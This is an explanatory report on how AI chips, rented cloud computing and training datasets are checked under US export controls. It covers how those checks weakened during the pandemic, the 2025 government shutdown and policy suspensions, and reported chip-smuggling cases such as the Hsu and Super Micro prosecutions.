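# Checking AI chips, cloud computing and training data during crises

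## What is checked in normal times, and by whom?

Companies that develop AI need specialised chips, computing capacity in data centres (their own or rented) and data to train their models. These come through long supply chains, with checks at various points. A US official may visit a warehouse in Singapore to see whether the chips an American firm shipped there have arrived and stayed. A cloud company asks a new customer who owns it. An engineer compares a downloaded dataset with the publisher's digital fingerprint of it before training starts. These checks are meant to protect supply-chain integrity, which means that a chip, cloud service or dataset is what its supplier claims and nobody has altered, swapped or diverted it on the way. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that the authorities have not authorised.

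Frontier models are the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers tend to use the amount of computation in the training run as a proxy. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Training at that scale takes tens of thousands of top-end chips running together for months, which is why governments that worry about frontier AI have ended up regulating hardware.

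The United States does most of that policing. Makers of advanced chips depend on US technology, software and tools, and the United States uses this dependence to claim jurisdiction over chips made abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports and enforces the rules. Since October 2022, it has required a licence to send chips above a performance threshold to China. The rules now measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

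### One chip, from design to data centre

A designer such as Nvidia sends its design file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry is the first party that could check whether US rules restrict the chip, but it may not be able to tell. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and that even a foundry that reads the file can struggle to work out how the finished chip will perform. BIS had earlier told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors, combined with high-bandwidth memory, as a warning sign. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also cross the performance threshold, so foundries had little to rely on except what the customer told them.

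The 2025 rule relies on things that can be measured. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can establish the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if, for instance, BIS has vetted the designer or the packager. Foundries also file quarterly reports in which BIS asks for the designer, the product names and the quantity sold. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

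Packaging firms mount the bare silicon on a base, often next to memory, and test the result. They matter to the check because a piece of silicon that appears to be below the threshold at the foundry can end up in a package that exceeds it.

The packaged chip then goes to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell. Some customers buy from Nvidia or the server builder directly, while others go through a distributor and then a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few big distributors and many small resellers scattered around the world. Whoever exports the servers files an electronic declaration before they leave. The exporter should also hold the invoice, the purchase order, a statement of end use and, where the rules require one, the export licence. BIS has the authority to compare these documents with the carrier's tracking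 data and the receiving warehouse's log, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They rate paper checks low in effectiveness because people can forge documents.

The exporter also makes a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. This usually means collecting a name, an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Exporters can also search the government's consolidated screening list, which includes the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. Exporters are supposed to trace end users all the way down the supply chain. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that gaps remain in the enforcement of these duties, and calls for stronger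 verification requirements for intermediaries.

Government officials may also visit the data centre. In an end-use check, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits a foreign buyer before shipment to confirm that it is genuine, or after shipment to confirm that it still has the goods and uses them as declared. The later visit is called a post-shipment verification. Export control officers posted to embassies and consulates carry out some checks, and special agents sent from the United States under the Sentinel Program carry out many others. If BIS cannot complete a check, the buyer may face closer scrutiny of later licence applications or be placed on the Unverified List or the Entity List, according to the International Trade Administration's *Un Country Commercial Guide*.

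A visit's usefulness depends on who is visited and what happens afterwards. The department's watchdog, Commerce Department OIG (2026), reviewed the checks meant to keep US goods out of Russia and Belarus. It found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments, records results, rates compliance and completes enforcement actions. Most AI chip cases involve other destinations, but the process is the same.

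Inspectors at a data centre compare serial numbers with records, but those records are limited. BIS knows from licences and export filings how much a buyer has received in total, but not what is in the building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres in the Data Center Validated End-User programme did have to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished that programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

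Stickers and serial numbers can also be faked. Attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and state, is harder to fake because it relies on a secret key stored in the device. A server sends a fresh challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server checks the signature. The data centre's operator or its customer can run this test without an official present, as long as the chip is switched on. By itself, the test shows which chip is replying, but not where it is or who is using it.

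### One block of cloud capacity

A company can also use a chip without taking delivery of it, by renting time on a cloud provider's servers. The provider owns the servers and rents them out by the hour. A reseller may buy a large block of this capacity and sell smaller portions to tenants, who use them to run training jobs. The provider checks the identity of its direct customer. If that customer is a reseller, the provider has to rely on it for the tenant's identity.

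For years US export law largely did not cover renting out computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had published advice that the service of providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but apparently could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in the region grew to meet that demand.

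The rule of November 2026 changed this. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop anyone getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and data centres that serve other customers when the chips arrive but later change use. Exporters must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats a refusal to supply these records as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules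 For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and tells clients that the law will then presume they know of a prohibited use.

It is still unclear how firm the rule's legal basis is. BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

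Once a tenant is running, the evidence is in the provider's logs. Access logs record who connected, when and from where. Allocation and billing records show how many chips the tenant had and for how long, and from these an auditor can calculate the work done, using a formula that Avellar and Grunewald give:

Computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

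Suppose a tenant rents 750 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, the tenant would need more than ten years to reach California's 10^26 operations. Getting there in three months would take about 32,500 H100s. The licensing threshold is therefore far below the scale of a frontier training run. That seems sensible if the worry is a customer who splits its work among providers, since it would have to use some forty unlinked data centres to stay under the threshold at each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud, because no provider could see such a pattern in its own logs alone.

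### One dataset

Checks on data are looser, and the developer does most of them. A large part of a training set usually starts as a web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves copies of the pages. The developer may run its own crawler or use a ready-made archive from Common Crawl, a non-profit. It may also license material from, for example, a newspaper publisher, whose contract may include a promise that it holds the rights. Paid contractors, often hired through a staffing company, write example answers or rank a model's outputs. The usual checks on this data are of the worker's identity and samples of the work.

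Before the training run, the developer filters the data, removes duplicates and mixes the sources. To check that a file has not changed, the developer can use a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash. If the hash of the file on the training cluster matches the one the supplier published, the file has almost certainly arrived intact. But a match is no evidence that the contents were sound to begin with. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. If somebody poisoned a web page before the crawler saved it, the hash will still match. To address that problem, the developer needs provenance, the record of where the data came from and what was done to it. The reliability of that record depends on the honesty and care of whoever filled it in.

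No US agency inspects training data the way BIS inspects chips. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but outsiders cannot easily check the summary against the training files.

### Why chips are the easiest to count

AI chips are easier to track than datasets or rented computing capacity. Few firms can make the best ones, and each chip has its own identifier and can be in only one place at a time. Datasets are harder to track because they can be copied elsewhere while the original stays where it was. Rented capacity is hard to check after a job ends because little remains of the job apart from the provider's records.

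Even so, counts of missing chips are rough. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025 that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have legally imported or made at home. Epoch AI does not treat the sum as an upper limit, and its own estimate adjusts for false allegations and unreported cases. There is no comparable figure for datasets, and it is hard to see how anyone would produce one.

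### Verification, audit and monitoring

People use the words "verification", "audit" and "monitoring" loosely. Verification is the general term for gathering information that shows with high confidence whether someone has kept a rule or a claim is true. An audit is periodic verification in which an independent party inspects someone else's records or premises. For example, an auditor might examine whether an exporter made the know-your-customer (KYC) checks it reported. Monitoring is continuous verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings, so it does not have to keep an inspector in the room.

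Any of these checks can be done properly and still miss a violation. The IAEA once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald give this as one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each state. Likewise, inspectors who visit a declared data centre, however thorough they are, learn little about an undeclared one.

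### Who wants to look closely?

Sellers have mixed motives for checking their customers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. Sellers must inquire if they see warning signs, and US rules forbid them to blind themselves on purpose, for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. But a seller that asks hard questions may lose the sale to a competitor that asks fewer. The risk of penalties gives sellers a reason to ask anyway. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a July 2025 settlement in which a supplier of chip-design software faced a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a Chinese entity.

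Buyers care a great deal whether their chips are genuine and their datasets intact, but they have much less reason to let outsiders see their customer lists or workloads. Even an honest data centre may have promised its clients confidentiality.

Governments are also divided internally. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for some earlier-generation chips to China case by case. It charges a 25 per cent tariff when those chips enter the country on their way to certain export customers, so it earns money from a trade it also polices. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

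### What a crisis takes away

Here, a crisis is a disruption that stops or overloads the people, networks or institutions that a check depends on. Sorting crises by which of these a check can no longer rely on is more useful than sorting them by cause, because a single cause can disrupt several at once. A war, for example, can close airports, cut cables and empty warehouses in the same week.

Inspectors may lose access, as when governments closed their borders in the spring of 2020 and obstructed checks that required an agent to fly in from the United States. Inspectors may also be able to travel but lack a working office to support them. During the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, federal agencies furloughed staff for six weeks.

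The political will to enforce checks can disappear even when staff and budgets remain. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of chip rules from the previous administration. The foundry checks described above rested partly on a licence requirement in that rule. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned BIS that foundries might conclude they no longer had to make these checks. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had continued to follow the rule. The episode therefore left the requirement in doubt but is not evidence that the checks lapsed. The November 2026 rule re-established the requirement so that it no longer depended on the AI Diffusion Rule.

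Buyers can't afford to refuse a doubtful offer in a shortage, because there is no spare supply. During the 2021 chip shortage, manufacturers whose usual suppliers had run out turned to brokers they hardly knew.

Some checks need a working network. Any check that contacts a distant server, or times its replies, works less well when traffic slows, as it did on Microsoft's cloud after damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea in September 2025.

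A failure is hardest to notice when a check relies on a shared service that can no longer be trusted, because the check still runs and produces results. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose network tools thousands of organisations used. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature, so customers who checked the signature installed them.

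## What happens to government chip checks when inspectors cannot travel or work?

US officials say that end-use checks in China stopped for more than two years before October 2022, which means the stop began no later than autumn 2020. Kevin Kurland, a senior export enforcement official at BIS, wrote in Senate testimony that the Chinese government "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years". The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily quotes him in *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at the time, had already told senators much the same, according to the newsletter's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). China's Ministry of Commerce has to schedule each visit, so BIS officers cannot carry out a check if the ministry does not answer.

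Yet the department's auditors later published figures showing checks in each of those years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, counts post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong and compares them with total exports. The totals cover all kinds of goods, and AI chips are a small part of them. The US fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2022 ended just before the date Kurland gave.

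| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

Both accounts can be true. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the auditors did not count the two separately, so some or all of the verifications in 2021 and 2022 may have been for Hong Kong. The auditors also counted verifications that BIS had approved, whether or not an officer made the visit. If an officer cannot get in, BIS can rate the check "unverified" and close it, so a blocked visit need not remain listed as unfinished.

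By a rough calculation, Hong Kong could account for the whole difference. Kurland says BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the first year after October 2022, a period that nearly coincides with fiscal 2023. The auditors counted 238 for that fiscal year, which leaves about 100 verifications that were either for Hong Kong or not yet done. If Hong Kong had anywhere near that many in earlier years, they would cover the 84 and the 62. This is only an inference, because Kurland's figure may include some checks made before shipment, which the auditors left out.

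The checks may not have stopped completely. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed nine Chinese parties from its Unverified List, which names foreign parties it has been unable to vet. According to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), BIS removed them because it had been able to verify them, but it did not explain how. Perhaps it accepted documents, or perhaps a few visits took place and the officials' "over two years" was slightly overstated. Either way, there's no sign of regular checking on the mainland between late 2020 and late 2022, and this is one of the few cases in which the officials responsible have openly said that a check lapsed.

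### Was it the pandemic?

The pandemic may have caused the stop, which began in 2020, the year governments closed their borders. Closed borders would not have kept out an officer already posted to the US embassy, but a lockdown might have made it hard for that officer to travel.

US officials blamed the Chinese government instead. In February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese parties on the Unverified List, and Axelrod said the listing would "signal to the PRC government the importance of their cooperation" in scheduling checks, according to WorldECR's *33 China-based companies added to BIS Unverified List* (2022). Neither Axelrod nor Kurland mentioned the pandemic in the statements that Export Compliance Daily reported.

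The ministry also seems to have been difficult at other times. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that it routinely constrained checks when she was in government, and sometimes allowed only half a day for one. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* reports that Alan Estevez, who headed BIS in 2022, welcomed a more helpful attitude that December but added that it was "not the first time we've seen such a change". If the ministry's cooperation had varied before, a virus can't fully explain why it was uncooperative.

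The way checks resumed doesn't settle why they stopped. They resumed soon after BIS threatened Chinese companies with heavier restrictions in October 2022, but most of the recovery came after China dismantled its pandemic restrictions in December 2022 and January 2023. Comparing checks before and after therefore cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the reopening. Estevez's remark is some evidence for the threat, since he made it on 6 December, before the reopening had got far. It seems most likely that the pandemic gave the ministry a reason to stop scheduling visits and that the ministry then found it convenient not to start again. How much of the stop each cause explains is unknown, because neither the officials nor the auditors broke down the missing visits by cause.

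The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could keep licence reviews going more easily than warehouse visits, for which it had no comparable fallback. Several US departments review each licence application, normally through a classified computer system. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, notes that BIS at times gave the other departments access to its own unclassified system, including during the pandemic and during long outages of the classified one.

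### The 60-day rule

In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for completing checks in a policy memorandum, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* summarises. If a check is not completed within 60 days of BIS requesting it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation then prevents a check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

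A buyer on the Unverified List can still receive many US goods, but exporters cannot use licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without a licence) to supply it, and they must get a signed statement from it for goods that need no licence. If the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS will often refuse the licence. A committee of several departments can add a company to that list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The accompanying rule changed the legal test so that a government's "sustained lack of cooperation" could count against a company even if the company had done nothing wrong.

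A ministry that ignores letters from Washington may listen to a large domestic manufacturer that is about to lose its suppliers, though this may seem unfair to the manufacturer. The same day, BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading memory-chip maker. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

The February listing, by comparison, carried no automatic threat that companies would be moved to the Entity List, and Kurland's account implies that no checks followed it before October. The number of checks rose quickly after October. Axelrod reported more than 90 completed within seven months, and Kurland reported over 130 in the first year. BIS also showed that it would act on the threat by moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

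The number of completed checks is a poor measure of their quality. An officer with half a day at a site can look at some serial numbers and talk to a manager, but can hardly account for thousands of chips. In December 2022 Estevez declined to say whether BIS had checked any particular company, or what it had found.

### Checks that BIS approved and lost track of

The audit also found failures unrelated to access. BIS specialists pick the shipments to verify and notify an export control officer, who makes the visit. The specialist then rates the result and sends it to a supervisor for closure, within 10 days if it is favourable and 5 if it is not. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in the five years were still open months or years later.

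Nobody had ever carried out 23 of those 99 checks. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million. BIS had the auditors black out their descriptions in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether any were AI chips. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not finished rating the result and passing it on. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, the specialists had not put the Chinese parties on BIS's internal watch list, and in five they had not opened a preliminary investigation when they should have.

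Managers learned of the 23 missed checks from the auditors. The case-tracking system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to find them by opening records one by one. The auditors blamed weak oversight and did not mention the pandemic, so the lapse is proven, but nobody has traced it to a crisis. It is still relevant because an office that can lose track of a check for years in ordinary conditions is unlikely to notice quickly when a crisis causes it to miss more.

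BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to track each verification from approval to closure and to report overdue ones to the head of enforcement. It disputed the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. That is partly fair, because BIS also investigates, detains shipments at ports and prosecutes. The auditors replied that end-use checks are still its main way to confirm that goods have stayed where they should. BIS also said it was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses", but the period audited began in October 2019, so more than a year of it fell under the first Trump administration.

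### The odds of meeting an inspector

The audit figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a buyer is to face a check at all. Suppose BIS checks each shipment with the same probability p, independently of the others. A single shipment then escapes with probability 1 − p, and n shipments all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets a check is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

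In fiscal 2022, each shipment had about a 0.003 per cent chance of being checked (62 divided by 2,023,405). A company that received 1,000 shipments had about a 3 per cent chance of at least one check, or about 9 per cent at the 2024 rate. The company would have needed about 22,600 shipments at the 2022 rate, or 7,100 at the 2024 rate, to have a 50 per cent chance of at least one check.

The odds of getting caught are lower than these odds of a check, because an officer may visit and notice nothing. If officers spotted a diversion half the time, the 9 per cent chance of a check in 2024 would mean about a 5 per cent chance of getting caught.

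The formula is only a rough guide, because BIS doesn't choose shipments at random. Its specialists use shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports to find the risky ones, so a crate of advanced servers should have a much higher p than a crate of machine parts. If BIS had aimed all its 2024 verifications at the riskiest 1 per cent of exports, someone who received 100 shipments in that group would have had a 62 per cent chance of at least one check. Anyone who received no shipments in that group would not have been checked.

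Targeting helps a great deal against careless buyers but much less against those who know how to avoid suspicion, for example by taking delivery in another country. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China through companies in Southeast Asia, and a shipment that an exporter declares for Malaysia does not appear in the figures for China and Hong Kong.

Shipments are not independent either. One warehouse visit may cover several deliveries, and a bad result should bring more scrutiny to the buyer's other orders. Repeated diversion is therefore riskier than the formula suggests, provided that the specialist passes the result on.

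### BIS's own figures

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 completed end-use checks in 73 countries. That is about a fifth more than the 1,509 GAO reported for 2023, and GAO's figure for 2013 was 1,033. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, so in nearly every case the goods had already left the United States by the time an officer looked at the buyer.

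Combined civil and criminal penalties rose much more steeply, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, while indictments rose from 112 to 162. The penalty total depends heavily on a few large settlements. The chip-design software case described earlier accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. Without it, the administrative total would have been close to the previous year's $10 million. A big fine may well deter other companies, but it usually punishes exports made years earlier, so it's a poor measure of how well BIS is watching shipments now.

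*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes rising penalties alongside a slowdown in the government's training and outreach for exporters. BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. Both could be true, and less training might even have led to more questions.

### The 43-day shutdown

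Those 1,840 checks all took place before the government shutdown began on 1 October 2025, the first day of the next fiscal year, so they do not show what happened during the shutdown.

International Trade Insights (2025), a law firm's blog, reported when the shutdown began that BIS would generally stop accepting and processing licence applications, except emergency ones, while its enforcement office would continue end-use checks and investigations. BIS later told Congress that the shutdown had slowed licence reviews, both in its own offices and at other agencies. It is not known whether officers abroad made their usual number of visits in those six weeks. An officer would struggle to inspect a site well if the analyst who selects the shipment or the usual contact at the host ministry were unavailable, but this is an inference about what might have gone wrong rather than evidence that checks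 failed.

When nobody processes licences, law-abiding exporters have to wait and their chips stay put. The delay costs companies money but does little to help smugglers, who don't apply for licences anyway. When nobody makes end-use checks, buyers can move chips that have already gone abroad without much fear of a visit. If some staff had to go home, it was therefore sensible to send the licensing staff and keep the enforcement staff at work.

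### Staff and licensing times

Inspectors can also become scarce without a government shutdown. At the end of fiscal 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 585 funded positions, 52 of them vacant. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Enforcement had grown from 171 positions in 2013 to 247, while licence review had grown only from 217 to 218. Yet BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, about 50% more than in 2013.

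Accounts of what has happened since are second-hand or incomplete. *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState, relays reporting by CBS News and The Atlantic. Former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement. Fifty departures would be about 9 per cent of the 533 positions filled in 2024, before counting any replacements. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a loss of roughly 20 per cent, but for the whole Commerce Department. BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026, and it has asked Congress for 290 more agents.

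The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had assigned BIS agents to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited serious threats against him. That is a small share of the nearly 200 agents, and there is no evidence that any chip case suffered. On 20 November 2026, the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

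The small number of agents abroad, about a dozen according to RedState, is perhaps more worrying. Officers posted to embassies and consulates made some 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 135 each, which is one every two working days. At that rate, the typical check is probably short. If those numbers are about right, losing one officer to illness, a closed airport or expulsion would mean well over 100 fewer checks in a year.

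Licensing has slowed too. BIS reports that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024, and notes that the law allows 90. An increase of two days looks respectable given the 43-day shutdown. Warren compares the 62 days with BIS's 2023 average of 38, which makes the slowdown look much worse. But 22 of the 24 days added since 2023 came by 2024, before the shutdown and before the present leadership took over, so neither can account for much of the increase.

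The average may also understate how long applications take, because it covers only those that BIS has finished processing. Warren's letter cites reports that some have waited indefinitely, and these would not count until BIS decides them. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2023. The workload is about to grow because the November 2026 rule on remote access also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, as Holland & Knight explain.

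None of this proves that anyone diverted a chip because a licence took longer. Slow licensing mainly hurts honest sellers, but it can also weaken verification indirectly, because the same small bureau writes rules, answers exporters, decides licences and investigates suspicious buyers, and a backlog in one job can draw staff away from another.

### When the government suspends its own rules

BIS also added no names to the Entity List for over a year, compared with 465 in 2023. Warren's letter dates the last additions before the pause to 9 October 2025, and Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, a Bulgarian news report, also puts them in October 2025. (Warren later asks in the same letter about four additions in 2026, apparently mistaking four published notices for additions.) The next additions came on 23 November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over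 Nvidia chips, and several related firms.

A shortage of inspectors doesn't explain that gap. Warren cites a Reuters report that the administration held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. BIS would say that the number of listings is a poor measure of toughness. It told Congress that it granted listed companies only 16 new licences in the last nine months of 2025, whereas the previous administration had granted them over 2,100. Granting fewer licences tightens controls on companies already on the list but doesn't affect unlisted ones.

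The pause may also have weakened the end-use checks. The 60-day rule works because companies fear being added to the Entity List. If BIS adds nobody for 13 months, a foreign ministry that wants to delay a visit has less to lose. No official has said that China went back to refusing checks during the pause, so for now this is only a risk.

BIS openly suspended a second safeguard, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a trade deal. The rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more by listed parties. Before that, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and exporters would not find that name in the government's screening list. The rule counts listed parties' stakes together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 per cent of a third, which together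 bring it under the restrictions. Control without ownership does not count, so a listed company that owns 49 per cent of another and picks its directors would not trigger the rule by itself.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it for a year from 10 November 2025, and in exchange China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Nearly all of that time fell within the government shutdown, when BIS was generally not processing licences. Companies that needed a licence because of who owned their customers therefore could not normally get one, and there is almost no experience of how the rule works in practice.

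The Affiliates Rule was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their truce by two months, as National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports. For several weeks, exporters did not know whether the rule's suspension would also be extended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the extension only days before the deadline, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moves the date to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason beyond the need to extend.

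Crowell & Moring advise clients that exporters must still look into ownership warning signs and follow the record-keeping rules during the suspension. The suspension removed the simple test that half-ownership by a listed company is enough to require a licence. Unless BIS acts again, the test returns when the suspension ends in January, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) advises companies to prepare for that.

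## How have restricted chips got past the checks?

Most recorded smuggling took place while inspectors could travel and government offices were open. Buyers hid behind shell companies, put false descriptions on shipping documents and, in the largest case, allegedly set out fake servers for inspectors.

The timing also makes it hard to blame the pandemic. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when the United States tightened its chip rules. His industry sources said that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. BIS was by then making checks in mainland China again, so the trade seems to have grown after the gap in checks ended. More likely, it grew because Chinese buyers would pay well for chips they could no longer get legally.

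### False labels and a shell company

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, pleaded guilty in a case US authorities called Operation Gatekeeper. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Hsu bought H100s and the newer H200s from a North Carolina supplier between October 2024 and May 2025 and lied on the shipping documents. The US attorney gave "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers" as an example of the false descriptions.

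Describing a server full of H100s as "computer servers" is accurate, but it leaves out the chips, which are the part that needs a licence. Unless somebody opens the box, the export declaration is only as reliable as the exporter who made it.

The supplier's know-your-customer check should have been harder to get past. Prosecutors described Hsu's company, Hao Global, as a shell with almost no assets, which paid for the chips with more than $50 million in transfers that traced back to China. The supplier might have stopped the order by asking how such a company could afford it. But some of the money came through a logistics firm in Hong Kong, so the supplier may not have seen that it came from China.

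Much of the $160 million in chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that, under the plea deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have arrived there. Those would be worth about $44 million at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by other H100 cases in the same study. Prosecutors say they seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and stopped about $100 million more from leaving.

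The document checks failed to stop Hsu and investigators caught up later, without a border closure or government shutdown affecting either. If customs were short of staff, officers would open fewer boxes and the same trick would work more often, but Hsu succeeded without such a shortage. Prosecutors have also charged two people in New York and Virginia with trying to mislabel chips bound for China, and those charges remain allegations.

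### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often sent these from the United States to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

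The Justice Department alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. These included at least $510 million of US-assembled servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the case as a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of hardware, which is a little broader than the department's claim.

The Justice Department's announcement gives no total for what reached China over the two years. According to case documents quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 could not store or use as many servers as it ordered, and "most of the servers" went to China. If prosecutors are right, the total is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, the range Epoch AI uses.

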